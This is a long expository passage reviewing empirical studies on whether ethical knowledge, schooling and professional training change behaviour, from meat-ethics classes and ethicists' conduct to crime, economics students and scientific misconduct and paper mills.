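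The trial had some weaknesses. Enrolment in the two groups was close to random for only some of the students, and all the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians. When Schwitzgebel and colleagues adjusted for students' differing habits and for other differences between the groups and periods, the result was significant for larger purchases (p = 0.03) but just missed significance for all purchases (p = 0.06).

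They also sent students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, and about 10% of the voucher users in each group bought a meal without meat. The similar rates are only weak evidence against the main result. Because nearly everyone bought meat with the vouchers, a change in the odds as large as the one in the purchase records would have reduced meat meals by only 2 or 3 percentage points. With 373 vouchers redeemed, the margin of error was about 6 points.

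The charity discussions were less encouraging. Schwitzgebel and colleagues asked both groups whether they planned to avoid spending a lot on luxuries, on a scale from −3 to 3. Students who had read Singer's argument against luxuries averaged −0.33, while students who had read about meat averaged 0.04. The first group may have reacted against the argument or realised how much they would have to give up. The researchers did not track donations, so nobody knows whether the argument changed what these students gave.

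### With and without the film

A vegetarian teacher or an upsetting film, rather than the argument, might have caused the fall in meat purchases. The same researchers therefore repeated the class in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), using teaching assistants with a variety of diets and showing the film to only about half of the students.

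This time, meat fell from 30% to 23% of purchases by the 113 students taking the courses, and stayed at about 30% among 226 students who weren't. The comparison group wasn't randomly chosen, but its members had bought meat about as often beforehand as the students taking the courses. The fall was similar whether or not the teaching assistant was a vegetarian, which makes it less likely that students were just copying their teachers.

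Students who saw the film cut their meat purchases by about 9 points, and those who didn't cut theirs by about 5. The difference between the two reductions has a margin of error of at least 6 points, so it is unclear how much the film added. Opinions changed just as much among students who didn't see it. Overall, the share of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%.

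Many students who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical went on eating it. After the class, 20% of their purchases contained meat, compared with 26% of other students' purchases. Aristotle's objection to Socrates applies here, since people who had accepted the moral conclusion acted on it only a little. It is also unclear whether the conclusion changed their behavior. In the first trial, the correlation between condemning factory-farmed meat and buying meat was only −0.13. Schwitzgebel and colleagues think that students may also have responded to the facts, their emotions or their classmates' example.

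The trials therefore support the information and reasoning routes together but do not show how much each contributed. In the first trial, the reduction lasted at least several weeks, with no sign of fading. The researchers had hoped to follow the second group for longer, but the COVID-19 pandemic closed the campus restaurants.

### Three years after a talk

*Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante, 2023) reports a trial with longer records that relied more on facts and less on moral argument. Economics students at Occidental College in Los Angeles heard a talk of about 50 minutes. Half of it covered how meat production warms the climate, and most of the rest covered the health benefits of eating less meat. Other classes heard about economic inequality instead. The researchers then tracked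 213 students' meals for three years, more than 100,000 in total.

Students who had heard the talk chose meat less often than students in the other classes, by 4.6 percentage points in the first year, 6.4 in the second and 9.7 in the third. The effect on each student probably didn't grow much. The average would have risen anyway because older students, who seem to have responded less, graduated and left the data. Among the 145 students who bought meals in all three years, the reductions were 7.5, 7.9 and 9.7 points, and chance could easily explain the differences between years.

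Accounts of the first year differ. Schwitzgebel and colleagues write that meat purchases had slowly returned to roughly their earlier level by the end of that year. According to The Vegan Society's *Research briefing*, the effect was strongest in the first semester but remained significant for the full academic year. The later data favour persistence, since an effect that had disappeared by the first summer would be unlikely to return in the second and third years.

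The size of the effect is less certain than the number of meals would imply, because Jalil and colleagues assigned whole classes to one talk or the other, and there were only ten classes. Before the talks, 59% of meals in one group and 65% in the other contained meat. The analysis adjusts for this difference, but one unusually receptive group of friends could still affect the result.

The students may also have eaten less meat for reasons other than concern for others. The talk gave them a selfish reason, their own health, and ended by urging them to cut down. They had also learned that beef causes more emissions than poultry or fish, so if the climate had been their main concern, they should have cut beef far more sharply than other meat. But over the three years, beef and other meat each fell by roughly a tenth, and the fall in beef wasn't statistically significant. This looks more like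 a general decision to eat less meat than a careful response to what they had learned about emissions.

### Learning that others cheat

Knowledge can also make people behave worse. *Peer Behavior Profoundly Influences Dishonesty* reports two experiments in which 617 people in total, with money at stake, could look up how dishonest their peers had been. When this information was free, people looked up more of it, which made them more likely to see others cheating and then to cheat themselves. When they had to pay for it, far fewer looked it up and fewer cheated.

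The researchers varied the price between experiments, so another difference between the two experiments may have contributed. People who were already inclined to cheat may also have searched harder. Some participants may have found an excuse in what they learned about their peers, whereas some people in the dictator game found one by avoiding information. The participants were curious about their peers, and satisfying that curiosity made some of them less honest.

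Learning that their peers are behaving well can also improve people's behaviour. At the end of the second meat-ethics class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Overall, 39% did so, but the share ranged from 5% to 79% across discussion groups. One teaching assistant reported that a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

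Facts about harm made people somewhat less willing to cause it, for weeks in the ethics trials and probably for years in the climate trial. But people became more willing to cheat after learning facts about cheating, and someone who simply wanted to know things would have looked up both kinds of facts.

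## Schooling, professional training and the conduct of ethicists

The ethics class and the climate talk each took about 50 minutes, while schooling lasts a decade or more and so has far more time to affect conduct. People with more schooling commit fewer crimes, but they also tend to differ in ability, patience and family background, and a boy who is already in trouble may leave school because of it. Changes in the law can help separate the effect of schooling from these other explanations. When a state raises the school-leaving age, some teenagers who would have left stay on, for reasons unrelated to their character.

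### Laws that kept children in school

*The Effect of Education on Crime* (Lochner and Moretti, 2004) used American compulsory schooling laws. Between 1914 and 1974, states changed the required years of schooling several times, sometimes reducing them. Lochner and Moretti took men aged 20 to 60 from the 1960, 1970 and 1980 censuses, which show who was in prison on the day of the count, and matched each man to the law in his state of birth when he was 14.

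The laws did keep people in school. According to Lochner and Moretti's 2002 working paper, the share of white men who dropped out of high school was 5.5 percentage points lower where states required at least 11 years than where they required eight or fewer. Attainment rose only after the laws changed, and states did not hire more police at the same time. If the laws affected crime only by lengthening education, then

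$$\text{effect of one year} = \frac{\text{change in crime due to the law}}{\text{change in years of schooling due to the law}}$$

By this method, an extra year of school reduced the chance of being in prison by about 0.1 percentage points for white men and 0.3 to 0.5 points for black men. Among men who had not finished high school, about 0.8% of white men and 3.6% of black men were in prison, so an extra year of school cut imprisonment by roughly a tenth.

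Arrests fell by a similar proportion, about 11% for each extra year of average schooling. The fall was nearly 30% for murder and assault but only about 6% for burglary. Arrests for robbery hardly changed and arrests for rape increased, which Lochner and Moretti could not explain. Better-educated young men also admitted to fewer crimes in a survey, so the police were probably not just treating them more leniently.

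In the 1950s and 1960s, Sweden extended compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, one group of municipalities at a time, so people of the same age went through different systems depending on where they lived. Hjalmarsson, Holmlund and Lindquist (2015), in *The Effect of Education on Criminal Convictions and Incarceration*, linked this reform to more than 30 years of crime records. For men, each extra year of schooling reduced the likelihood of a conviction by 6.7% and of a prison sentence by 15.5%.

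The 2011 working paper by Hjalmarsson and colleagues, which used a smaller sample and found slightly larger effects, has the easiest version of this calculation to follow. The reform lengthened men's education by only 0.28 years on average, because many would have stayed in school anyway. The estimates imply that it cut the share of men with a conviction by about 0.7 percentage points. Dividing that reduction by 0.28 gives roughly 2.4 points for a full year of schooling, compared with the roughly 32% of men who had a conviction.

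The working paper also found that schooling reduced convictions among women, but the published version, which covered 70% of the relevant population instead of 25%, found no significant effect.

Municipalities volunteered for the reform, so Hjalmarsson and colleagues compared how crime changed within each one instead of comparing early adopters directly with late ones. It is harder to be sure that the extra years of schooling were responsible, because the reform also kept pupils of different abilities in the same classes for longer. The old system had sent the ablest to a separate school at about 11 or 13. Weaker pupils may have stayed out of trouble after the reform because they had abler classmates.

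Both studies also concern people who would have left school as early as the law allowed. American laws that kept boys in high school had little effect on how many finished college. These results therefore provide no evidence on whether a doctorate makes anyone more law-abiding.

### Wages, time in class or knowledge

School could reduce crime by raising wages, which give people more to lose. Lochner and Moretti checked whether this could account for the whole effect of schooling on arrests. Men who finished high school earned about 60% more than those who didn't, and other research had found that arrests fall by 1% to 2% when wages for unskilled work rise by 1%. At those rates, if ten more men in every hundred finished high school, higher wages alone would cut arrests by 5% to 10%. The actual effect was in about the same range, so wages could explain it even if school didn't make the men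 care more about their victims.

More recent American school-leaving laws reduced crime without raising wages much. *Why does education reduce crime?* (Bell, Costa and Machin, 2022) studied changes in the school-leaving age between 1980 and 2010. In their 2018 working paper, the researchers found that arrests of men aged 15 to 24 fell by about 6%. Arrests rose by about 9% in Texas, which lowered its leaving age from 17 to 16 in 1985. But the reforms had at best "very modest effects" on educational attainment and wages, according to IZA, the research institute that published the working paper.

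The fall in arrests is partly because pupils can't commit crimes elsewhere while they are in class. In *Youth Crime and Delinquency In and Out of School*, Boshoff, Machin and Sandi (2025) used differences in when English secondary schools close to compare pupils' offending in and out of school. They found that pupils commit more thefts, robberies and serious assaults when school is out, but fewer minor violent offences, presumably because school brings together boys who dislike each other.

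Arrests also stayed lower after the boys left school. Bell and colleagues attribute most of this to "dynamic incapacitation". A sixteen-year-old who spends the year in school doesn't acquire a criminal record or learn from older friends how to steal cars, so he is less likely to commit crimes at twenty-two. If this is right, a well-supervised football club might have reduced crime as much as the lessons did.

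*Education and criminal behavior* (2015) found that making vocational courses in Sweden longer and more academic reduced property crime but did not significantly reduce violent crime. Most of the effect came in the third year after enrolment, when pupils on the longer course were still at school.

Other studies show that schools can reduce crime without raising test scores. Machin and Sandi (2024) review dozens of them in *Crime and Education*. Children who attended public preschools in Boston were less likely to end up in juvenile detention, although they did no better on later state tests. Mental health services in schools cut pupils' involvement with youth courts by about 25%, again without affecting average scores.

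Machin and Sandi also describe work by James Heckman and colleagues on American men in the lowest tenth for both cognitive skills and other qualities, such as self-esteem and a sense of control over one's life. Heckman's team estimated that raising these men to the top tenth in the other qualities would substantially reduce their risk of prison, while the same rise in cognitive skills would reduce it only slightly. These estimates are less secure than those from changes in the law, because they compare men whose skills already differed.

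Schooling may help people commit some crimes. Hjalmarsson and colleagues cite an earlier study by Lochner in which more education was associated with slightly more arrests for white-collar crime, though the link could have been due to chance.

Compulsory schooling reduces crime among men who would otherwise have left school early. Higher wages, supervision and the company they keep can explain most of this reduction, and it is unclear whether what they learn from books also contributes.

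### What economics students learn about people

University courses differ far more in content than compulsory schooling does, so they are better for studying the effects of particular knowledge. Economics has attracted the most research because its textbook model assumes that people pursue their own interests.

In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) had students talk in groups of three and then play a single prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two for real money. Mutual cooperation earned each player $2 and mutual defection $1, while a lone defector got $3 and the partner nothing. The researchers added a random amount to each payment so that nobody could work out what anyone else had done. Economics majors defected in 60% of their choices and other students in 39%. More of the economics students were men, who defected more often, but a gap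 of about 17 percentage points remained after adjusting for sex, year of study and the rules of the game.

The gap in defection between economics majors and other students depended on whether players could make promises. Without promises, economics majors defected in 72% of their choices and other students in 47%. When players could promise to cooperate, the rates were 29% and 26%. The promises were unenforceable, so a purely selfish player would have broken them. This suggests that many economics majors were willing to cooperate but expected their partners to defect.

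Frank and colleagues also asked professors in 23 disciplines about their giving. Of the economists, 9% gave nothing to charity, compared with 1% to 4% in other groups of disciplines, but that 9% was only seven of the 75 economists. Given their incomes, economists as a group gave about 91% of the expected amount, and they reported slightly more volunteering than average.

Selfish people may be more likely to choose economics, so none of this shows that economics courses make people selfish. Frank and colleagues found that students defected less often in later years of university. The psychologist Adam Grant notes that defection fell from 54% in the first two years to 40% in the last two among students of other subjects, but did not fall significantly among economics majors. However, the study compared different students at one point in time, and some of the less cooperative ones may have changed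 subject or left.

Even the basic finding may not extend beyond games. Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, argued that researchers should watch how students behave outside them. They left stamped, addressed envelopes containing $10 in classrooms, as if someone had lost them. Students in economics classes returned 56% and students in other classes 31%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that economics students are much less honest than others, though 64 envelopes are too few to show that they are more honest.

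Frey and Meier (2003) had better data on real giving. Each term, the University of Zurich asks its students whether they want to contribute to funds for students in need. Quartz's *Economics is making us greedier* reports that, among about 28,000 students, 62% of economics students gave, compared with 69% of the others. But the groups already differed before their first lecture, when 71% of new economics students and 75% of other new students gave. Frey and Meier concluded that less generous people choose economics, and that the teaching doesn't make them less generous.

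Later research has tried to separate the two by measuring the same students twice. The estimated effect of an economics course is the change in its students' selfishness over a term minus the change in a comparison group's. Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish?*, did this with four intermediate microeconomics courses at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They found no discernible effect on students' own selfishness or on how selfish they thought other people were.

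Sundemo and Löfgren (2025), in *Do business and economics studies erode prosocial values?*, reached the opposite conclusion after following more than 900 students on a business and economics degree. These students became less prosocial relative to the comparison group, and the youngest changed most. The two results are compatible if the change takes years, or if it comes from fellow students and job prospects instead of lectures. Degree students are exposed to all of these, so this design can't isolate the effect of what they learned.

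Randomly assigning economics lessons isolates their effect. In *The Rapid Evolution of Homo Economicus* (2016), John Ifcher and Homa Zarghamee gave people brief economics lessons in a laboratory, which made them play games more selfishly. This is the best evidence that the content of the lessons can matter, though people who had just heard how a rational player behaves may have treated the next game as a test of whether they understood. Nobody knows whether the lessons also made them less kind outside the laboratory.

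It seems clear that economics attracts somewhat less generous people, but less clear that studying it makes people less generous. If it does, one reason may be that the textbook model describes most people poorly. In the experiment by Frank and colleagues, students outside economics cooperated in 61% of their choices, so a student who learned to expect everyone to defect had learned something false.

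### Medical students and empathy

The best-known study of medical training suggests that it makes students less empathic, even though it teaches them to help others. In 2009 Mohammadreza Hojat and colleagues reported on 456 students at Jefferson Medical College in Philadelphia, who answered an empathy questionnaire when they arrived and at the end of each year. Their scores hardly changed for two years, then fell during the third year, when students start to spend most of their time with patients, and stayed lower until graduation.

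Hojat's questionnaire mainly measures attitudes, such as whether doctors should try to understand what their patients feel. After a year on a busy ward, a student may agree less strongly that they should, because doing so now seems hard, but may still treat patients kindly. Only 121 of the students identified themselves on all five occasions, though the pattern was similar among the rest. The study also had no comparison group of young people in other demanding jobs, whose scores might have fallen too.

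Reviews of the wider literature have been sceptical that medical students' empathy declines. Jerry Colliver and colleagues re-examined the research in 2010 and found only a very weak decline, and low and varying response rates made even that doubtful. A systematic review by Frederikke Andersen and colleagues in 2020 found that scores fell in some studies but not in others. In 2017 Karen Smith, Greg Norman and Jean Decety reported that medical students' scores fell on Hojat's questionnaire but rose on some other measures of empathy.

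Medical school may therefore lower some students' ideals without making them care less about people. This research also provides no good evidence that learning how illness works makes students more compassionate, even though they learn more about human suffering than almost anyone else.

### Tests of moral reasoning

Economics and medicine teach facts that people can use well or badly. Moral knowledge is more directly relevant, because the reasoning route predicts that someone who understands what is right is more likely to do it.

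Most tests of moral reasoning derive from the work of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought people progress through stages. In his account, small children worry about punishment, most adults about the approval of others and the law, and a minority about general principles. In his best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz can't afford a drug that would save his dying wife and must decide whether to steal it. In the Moral Judgment Interview, people explain what Heinz should do, and an examiner scores their reasons. In the Defining Issues Test, they rate and rank a list of considerations, and score higher if they favour principles. On either test, someone who thinks Heinz should steal the drug can get the same score as someone who thinks he shouldn't.

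*Intelligence and Moral Development* (Fair and Fasko, 2025) reviews eight decades of research on how such scores relate to intelligence. Academically able students tend to score higher on the Defining Issues Test, though not consistently. In one older study, older children of average intelligence did better on two parts of a moral interview than younger children of high intelligence, which suggests that experience can matter more than ability. A German study of 129 children aged six to eight found no link between reasoning ability and how they judged acts like stealing another child's sweets. Fair and Fasko criticize many researchers for equating intelligence with giftedness, which schools define in different ways.

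The Defining Issues Test may also measure qualities other than moral insight. Like the surveys of prejudice, it can make people with liberal views look morally better. Nicholas Emler and colleagues found in 1983 that conservative and moderate students could raise their scores by answering as a left-wing radical would. These students had evidently understood the "higher" reasons but didn't find them persuasive.

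Moral reasoning has some connection with behaviour. Augusto Blasi reviewed the research in 1980 and found that people who reasoned at higher stages tended to be more honest and altruistic, though the evidence for this was weaker than the evidence that delinquents reason differently from others. In 2006 Geert Jan Stams and colleagues combined 50 studies and found that juvenile delinquents scored 0.76 standard deviations lower on moral reasoning than other young people. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen delinquent would score lower than a randomly chosen non-delinquent about 70% of the time.

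That is a much stronger link than most in the research on kindness, but it partly reflects which groups were compared. The difference was largest for delinquents who were in custody or had low intelligence. Boys in detention also have good reason to think about punishment. In 2011, Eveline van Vugt and colleagues combined studies of whether offenders reoffended and found a correlation with moral development of only 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation. Moral reasoning therefore seems to distinguish offenders from non-offenders much better than it predicts whether an offender will reoffend.

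Fair and Fasko mention a model in which good conduct depends on noticing that a situation raises a moral question, reasoning about it, wanting to act on the answer and having the character to do so. Reasoning tests measure only the second of these. The review also cites patients whose prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, was damaged before they were 16 months old. Their intelligence was normal, but they never learned moral rules, and they stole and were sexually aggressive.

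Better thinking can still help a person who already cares about others and is willing to listen. Fair and Fasko retell the story of Mac, a boy in a juvenile corrections centre who screamed at a staff member for trying to inspect his bag. It held irreplaceable photographs of his grandmother, and he assumed the staff member would take them. Other boys pointed out that he had never considered why she had to inspect the bag. Someone who loves his grandmother can presumably learn to see why another person's job matters too.

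### How ethics professors behave

If moral knowledge improves conduct, people who study morality for a living should behave better than their peers. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in a series of studies. In the largest, published in 2014, they surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about eight topics, including eating meat, giving to charity, voting, donating blood and replying to students' emails.

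Opinions on meat differed greatly, but what the professors reported eating did not.

| | Thought regularly eating mammals' meat was bad | Ate some at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics professors | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Other professors | 19% | 45% |

The 8-point difference between ethicists and professors outside philosophy has a margin of error of about 10 points, and ethicists ate slightly more meat than other philosophers. So the survey rules out a large effect of ethical expertise on diet, but not a small one. Conviction made a difference of only about 6 percentage points among students in the second meat-ethics class. If it made as little difference to professors, the 41-point gap in opinion would produce a gap of two or three points in meat-eating at dinner, which this survey could not have detected.

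Ethicists also set stricter standards for giving to charity. But the link between what people thought they should give and what they said they gave was weaker among ethicists than in the other two groups. Ethicists did not behave clearly better than both of the other groups on any of the eight matters.

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on self-report. Schwitzgebel and Rust sent professors emails that appeared to come from students, and ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other fields each answered about 60% of them. In an earlier study, they used public records to measure how often professors voted over eight years. Ethicists and political philosophers voted about as often as other philosophers and professors in other fields. Political scientists voted 10% to 15% more often, so professional interest in a subject can go with taking part in it more, though their interest was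 in politics rather than duty.

At conferences of the American Philosophical Association, Schwitzgebel, Rust and colleagues counted how often people talked during a lecture, let the door slam or left rubbish at their seats. Audiences at ethics sessions were generally no more courteous than audiences at other sessions, though those at environmental ethics sessions left less rubbish. Schwitzgebel had also found in 2009 that fairly obscure ethics books were about 50% more likely to be missing from academic libraries than comparable philosophy books on other subjects.

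Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed 277 people at a conference, and most said that ethicists behave no better on average than other philosophers.

### Why ethicists might be no better

Schwitzgebel suggests that most people aim to be about as good as those around them, not to be good by an absolute standard. On this view, an ethicist who decides that eating meat is wrong, but sees her colleagues eating it, concludes that she can do the same and still be a decent person. Her moral reasoning changes her opinion of everyone's behaviour, including her own, but not how she compares with her peers.

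Skill in argument might also lead some ethicists to behave better and others to behave worse, leaving the average about the same. A professor who can explain why we should give more to the poor can also make a good case that his own circumstances are different.

Schwitzgebel and Rust also consider the more hopeful possibility that some people go into ethics because right and wrong don't come naturally to them, and that they would have behaved worse than their colleagues without studying it. In that case, moral knowledge would improve their behavior a good deal, but comparing ethicists with other professors would not show it. Self-selection could also work the other way, if unusually conscientious people choose ethics and studying it does not improve their behavior.

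The measures are also weak. Voting and tidiness are minor virtues, and a philosopher who slams a door may still behave well in more important matters. People who attend ethics sessions aren't necessarily ethicists, and nobody knows who took the library books. Much of academic ethics is also abstract, so someone who has spent twenty years on whether moral statements can be true has had little professional reason to think about the ethics of what they eat. And because the comparison group is other professors, who also spend their lives reading and arguing, the comparison can't show whether ethicists differ from people who never think about morality.

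But these problems affect each study differently, so the studies are stronger evidence together, and none found ethicists to behave much better. In 2019 Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and again found that ethicists behaved no better on the vast majority of issues. The exception was meat, as these ethicists both disapproved more of eating it and reported eating less. To find out whether studying ethics had changed them, researchers would have to follow the same people from before they chose the subject, as the better studies of economics students do.

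## Research misconduct among scientists

A scientist's daily work depends on honesty, whereas a philosopher can teach ethics without having to practise much of it. Universities select scientists for ability and perhaps for curiosity, then train them to find out what is true. If wanting to know the truth makes people honest, scientists should handle their data honestly.

A chemist who makes up a melting point learns nothing about the compound, so someone who wanted only to know the answer would never make one up. Scientists who fabricate data must also want something else, such as a job or a prize, or feel sure that they already know the answer. Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who invented the data for dozens of papers, told a reporter that he had been looking for beauty instead of truth.

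### Four ways to count misconduct

Most estimates come from surveys that ask scientists whether they have committed misconduct. Fanelli (2009), in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, combined seven such surveys and found that about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once. The true average is plausibly between 0.9% and 4.5%. Only about 1% said yes when the questions used the words "fabrication" or "falsification", so many scientists evidently improve their results without considering it falsification. Such changes are sometimes legitimate, as when a scientist removes an obvious instrument error.

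Fanelli considers 2% an underestimate because people who have committed fraud have reason to deny it or not return the questionnaire. In one of the surveys, 4.9% of biomedical trainees in San Diego said they had modified results, but 81% said they would select, omit or fabricate data to get a grant or a publication. That question grouped fabricating data with omitting some, so it probably makes the trainees look worse than they were.

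Asking about colleagues removes the need to protect oneself. In 12 surveys, about 14% of scientists knew of a colleague who had fabricated, falsified or modified data. This doesn't mean that 14% of scientists do it, because each may have several colleagues who would know. Suppose that 2% of scientists are guilty and that each scientist would find out about any guilty person among k close colleagues. The share who know of at least one case is then

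$$1 - 0.98^k$$

which reaches 14% when k is seven or eight. Both survey results could therefore be accurate. One survey limited double counting by asking only one researcher per department about the past three years, and about 5% had seen fabrication or falsification. Witnesses can also be wrong about what they saw. In one study, 24% of the cases they described did not meet the American government's definition of misconduct.

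Later surveys have hardly changed these estimates. *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices*, published in 2026, still puts the share of researchers who admit to misconduct at 2% to 3%, based on three meta-analyses. The latest, by Yu Xie and colleagues in 2021, found that 2.9% of researchers admitted to fabrication, falsification or plagiarism and that 15.5% had witnessed it in others.

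Other methods examine papers instead of people. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, cite a check of more than 20,000 articles from 1995 to 2014 that found inappropriately duplicated images in 3.8% of them. At least half of these cases looked deliberate. Such a check detects only reused images, so it misses invented numbers.

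Retractions are much rarer. Since 2000, journals have retracted about 11 of every 10,000 papers, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*. Journals also retract papers for honest mistakes, and *Can I trust this paper?* reports that estimates of the share involving fraud range from 20% to 94%. The same article counts more than 4,000 retractions in 2022, more than 10,000 in 2023 and about 5,000 in 2024. The 2023 peak mostly reflects one publisher cleaning up its journals, not a change in scientists' honesty. Wiley had bought the publisher Hindawi and retracted nearly 11,000 Hindawi papers over two years.

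Routine audits avoid many of these problems, because inspectors can check the raw data without waiting for a confession or a complaint. Fanelli reports that, after audits between 1977 and 1990, the US Food and Drug Administration found 2% of clinical investigators guilty of serious misconduct. This matches the surveys, though it covers only people who ran medical trials, and inspectors can't catch everyone.

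### Why the Dutch rates are higher

A national survey in the Netherlands found rates of misconduct well above 2%. Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022, *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*) invited researchers in all fields, and 6,813 completed the questionnaire. In the previous three years, an estimated 4.3% had fabricated data, 4.2% had falsified research and 8.3% had done at least one of the two.

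The higher figures may come from the way the survey asked its questions. It used randomised response, a method that lets chance protect the guilty. In the simplest version, each person secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If π is the share of people who are guilty, the share who answer "yes" is

$$\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\pi, \quad\text{so}\quad \pi = 2\lambda - 1$$

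If 52% answer "yes", for example, about 4% are guilty, but nobody can tell which "yes" answers are theirs. Guilty people therefore have less reason to lie.

This protection makes the estimates less precise. The Dutch figure for fabrication has a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points, about three times what a direct question would give with the same number of people. The method also relies on people following unusual instructions. In the coin version, the estimate rises by about 2 points if 2% of the innocent people told to answer truthfully tick "yes" by mistake, and falls by 2 points if 2% of the people told to say "yes" refuse.

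The Dutch results show some signs of such errors. The shares of people who had invented data and who had altered data add up to 8.5%, and 8.3% had done at least one of the two, so only about 0.2% had done both. That is the overlap we would see if the two kinds of fraud were unrelated, but we would expect people who invent data to be willing to alter it too. Among arts and humanities scholars, the estimated share who had done at least one (8.4%) is more than the sum of the two separate shares (6.8%), which is impossible in a real population. The margins of error are wide enough to explain both oddities, but the oddities are still a reason to treat 8.3% as a rough estimate.

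It is also uncertain whether randomised response makes people more candid about misconduct. The Dutch survey had no comparison group that was asked the same questions directly. Fanelli describes a survey of 94 economists that compared the two methods. Randomised response produced no more admissions than direct questioning, but the sample was too small to settle the matter.

A Norwegian survey, reported in *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers* (Kaiser, Drivdal and colleagues, 2021), found far less misconduct than the Dutch one. It received 7,291 responses, and only 0.2% to 0.3% of respondents admitted to fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Dutch researchers are unlikely to be more than ten times as dishonest as Norwegian ones, so most of this gap probably comes from differences between the surveys. In both countries, fewer than a quarter of the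 researchers invited are known to have taken part, and those who didn't respond may have committed misconduct more often.

### Lesser breaches

Questionable research practices are much more common than fraud. About half of the Dutch researchers (51%) said they often engaged in at least one of 11 such practices, with "often" meaning 5 or more on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The most common were leaving sound studies with negative results unpublished (17.5%) and saying too little about a study's flaws (17%). Others, such as neglecting junior colleagues (15%) or taking poor notes (14.5%), are unhelpful or sloppy but don't deceive anyone.

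These totals depend heavily on what the researchers count. Agnoli, Wicherts and colleagues (2017), in *Questionable research practices among italian research psychologists*, asked psychologists about ten practices and found that 88% admitted to at least one. Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024), in *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, surveyed 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in four other countries, and concluded that questionable practices were widespread but not used systematically. Most scientists therefore seem to use such practices occasionally, and far fewer use them regularly.

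### Fraud as a business

Businesses called paper mills now sell research misconduct, which surveys treat as something a researcher does alone. They mass-produce fake or very poor research articles and sell places on the list of authors. Richardson and colleagues compiled a list of nearly 33,000 suspected paper-mill articles and found that the number was doubling every 1.5 years, while the total number of scientific papers doubles every 15 years. They acknowledge that part of the difference may arise because more people now look for fakes.

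Some editors seem to be involved. The journal *PLOS ONE* names the editor who handled each article, so Richardson and colleagues could test whether some editors had accepted more bad papers than chance would explain. They identified 45 suspicious editors out of more than 18,000 (0.25%). These 45 had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30% of those it later retracted. More than half of them had also written articles that the journal retracted. One group, spread over four countries, mostly sent their papers to one another.

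Richardson and colleagues also followed a business called ARDA, which advertises journals where it can guarantee publication. Its list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. When an index of respectable journals removed some of them, ARDA replaced them with others. One journal on its list, about HIV care, published an article about roasting hazelnuts.

Nobody knows how many fake papers remain undetected. The same team estimated that paper mills may have produced 100 times as many articles as it had identified (New York Times, 2025). That would be more than three million, about eight times another recent estimate of 400,000 over the past 20 years.

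In the newest large study, *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to recognise the style of titles and abstracts from retracted paper-mill articles, then ran it on 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. It flagged 9.9% of them overall, and the share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. The share fell slightly after 2022, which could mean that publishers have become better at stopping paper mills, or that the mills have switched to templates the model doesn't recognise.

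A flagged paper may be genuine. In two tests, the model caught 87% of paper-mill papers but flagged 4% of presumably genuine papers in one test and 1% in the other. If it made mistakes at these rates among all cancer papers, the true share of fakes would be about 7% or 10%, respectively. The false-alarm rate for American papers must be below 4%, because the model flagged only 2% of them. The model flagged 36% of Chinese papers, but its false-alarm rate could be higher for these, because few of the genuine papers it was trained on came from mainland China. Scancar and colleagues find it reassuring that 90% of the paper-mill papers the model missed were Chinese, but this provides little reassurance, because roughly 90% of all the paper-mill papers in the tests seem to have been Chinese.

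Paper mills are weak evidence about people who love research, because many of their customers may never have wanted to do any. Richardson and colleagues cite a survey of junior doctors at large hospitals in southwest China, in which 46.7% said they had bought or sold papers, let others write papers for them or written them for others. A surgeon who needs a publication to get promoted may have no more interest in the topic than a student who buys an essay. But the editors who let such papers through are usually scientists themselves, and their training did not stop them.

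### Pressure, norms and the risk of getting caught

The Dutch survey also measured researchers' working conditions and beliefs. The table shows the expected rates for a researcher who scores one standard deviation above average on each factor. These rates are calculated from the published estimates, which adjust for the other factors.

| One standard deviation more of | Frequent questionable practices (average 51%) | Fabrication or falsification (average 8.3%) |
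|---|---|---|
| Pressure to publish | 56% | 9.0% (not significant) |
| Belief in scientific norms | 48% | 6.7% |
| Expecting reviewers to notice | 51% (not significant) | 5.4% |

Pressure to publish was associated with cutting corners but not clearly with fraud. The estimate for fraud is so imprecise that pressure could raise the odds of fraud by more than half or even lower them. Researchers who thought reviewers would probably detect bad practice were less likely to have committed fraud. This fits the simple model of lying described earlier, in which people weigh the chance and consequences of being caught against the gain. Fraud could also affect what researchers think of reviewers, because someone who has published invented data has learned that reviewers don't always notice.

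Scientific norms are ideals that the sociologist Robert Merton described in the 1940s. They include sharing results, testing claims sceptically and working for knowledge instead of personal gain. Researchers who believed in them more strongly reported less of both kinds of misbehaviour. But nearly all researchers endorse these norms, with an average score of 6.1 out of 7, though they gave their peers only 4.2 for living up to them. People also tend to adjust their principles to fit what they have already done, so misconduct may weaken belief in the norms, and weak belief may also lead to misconduct.

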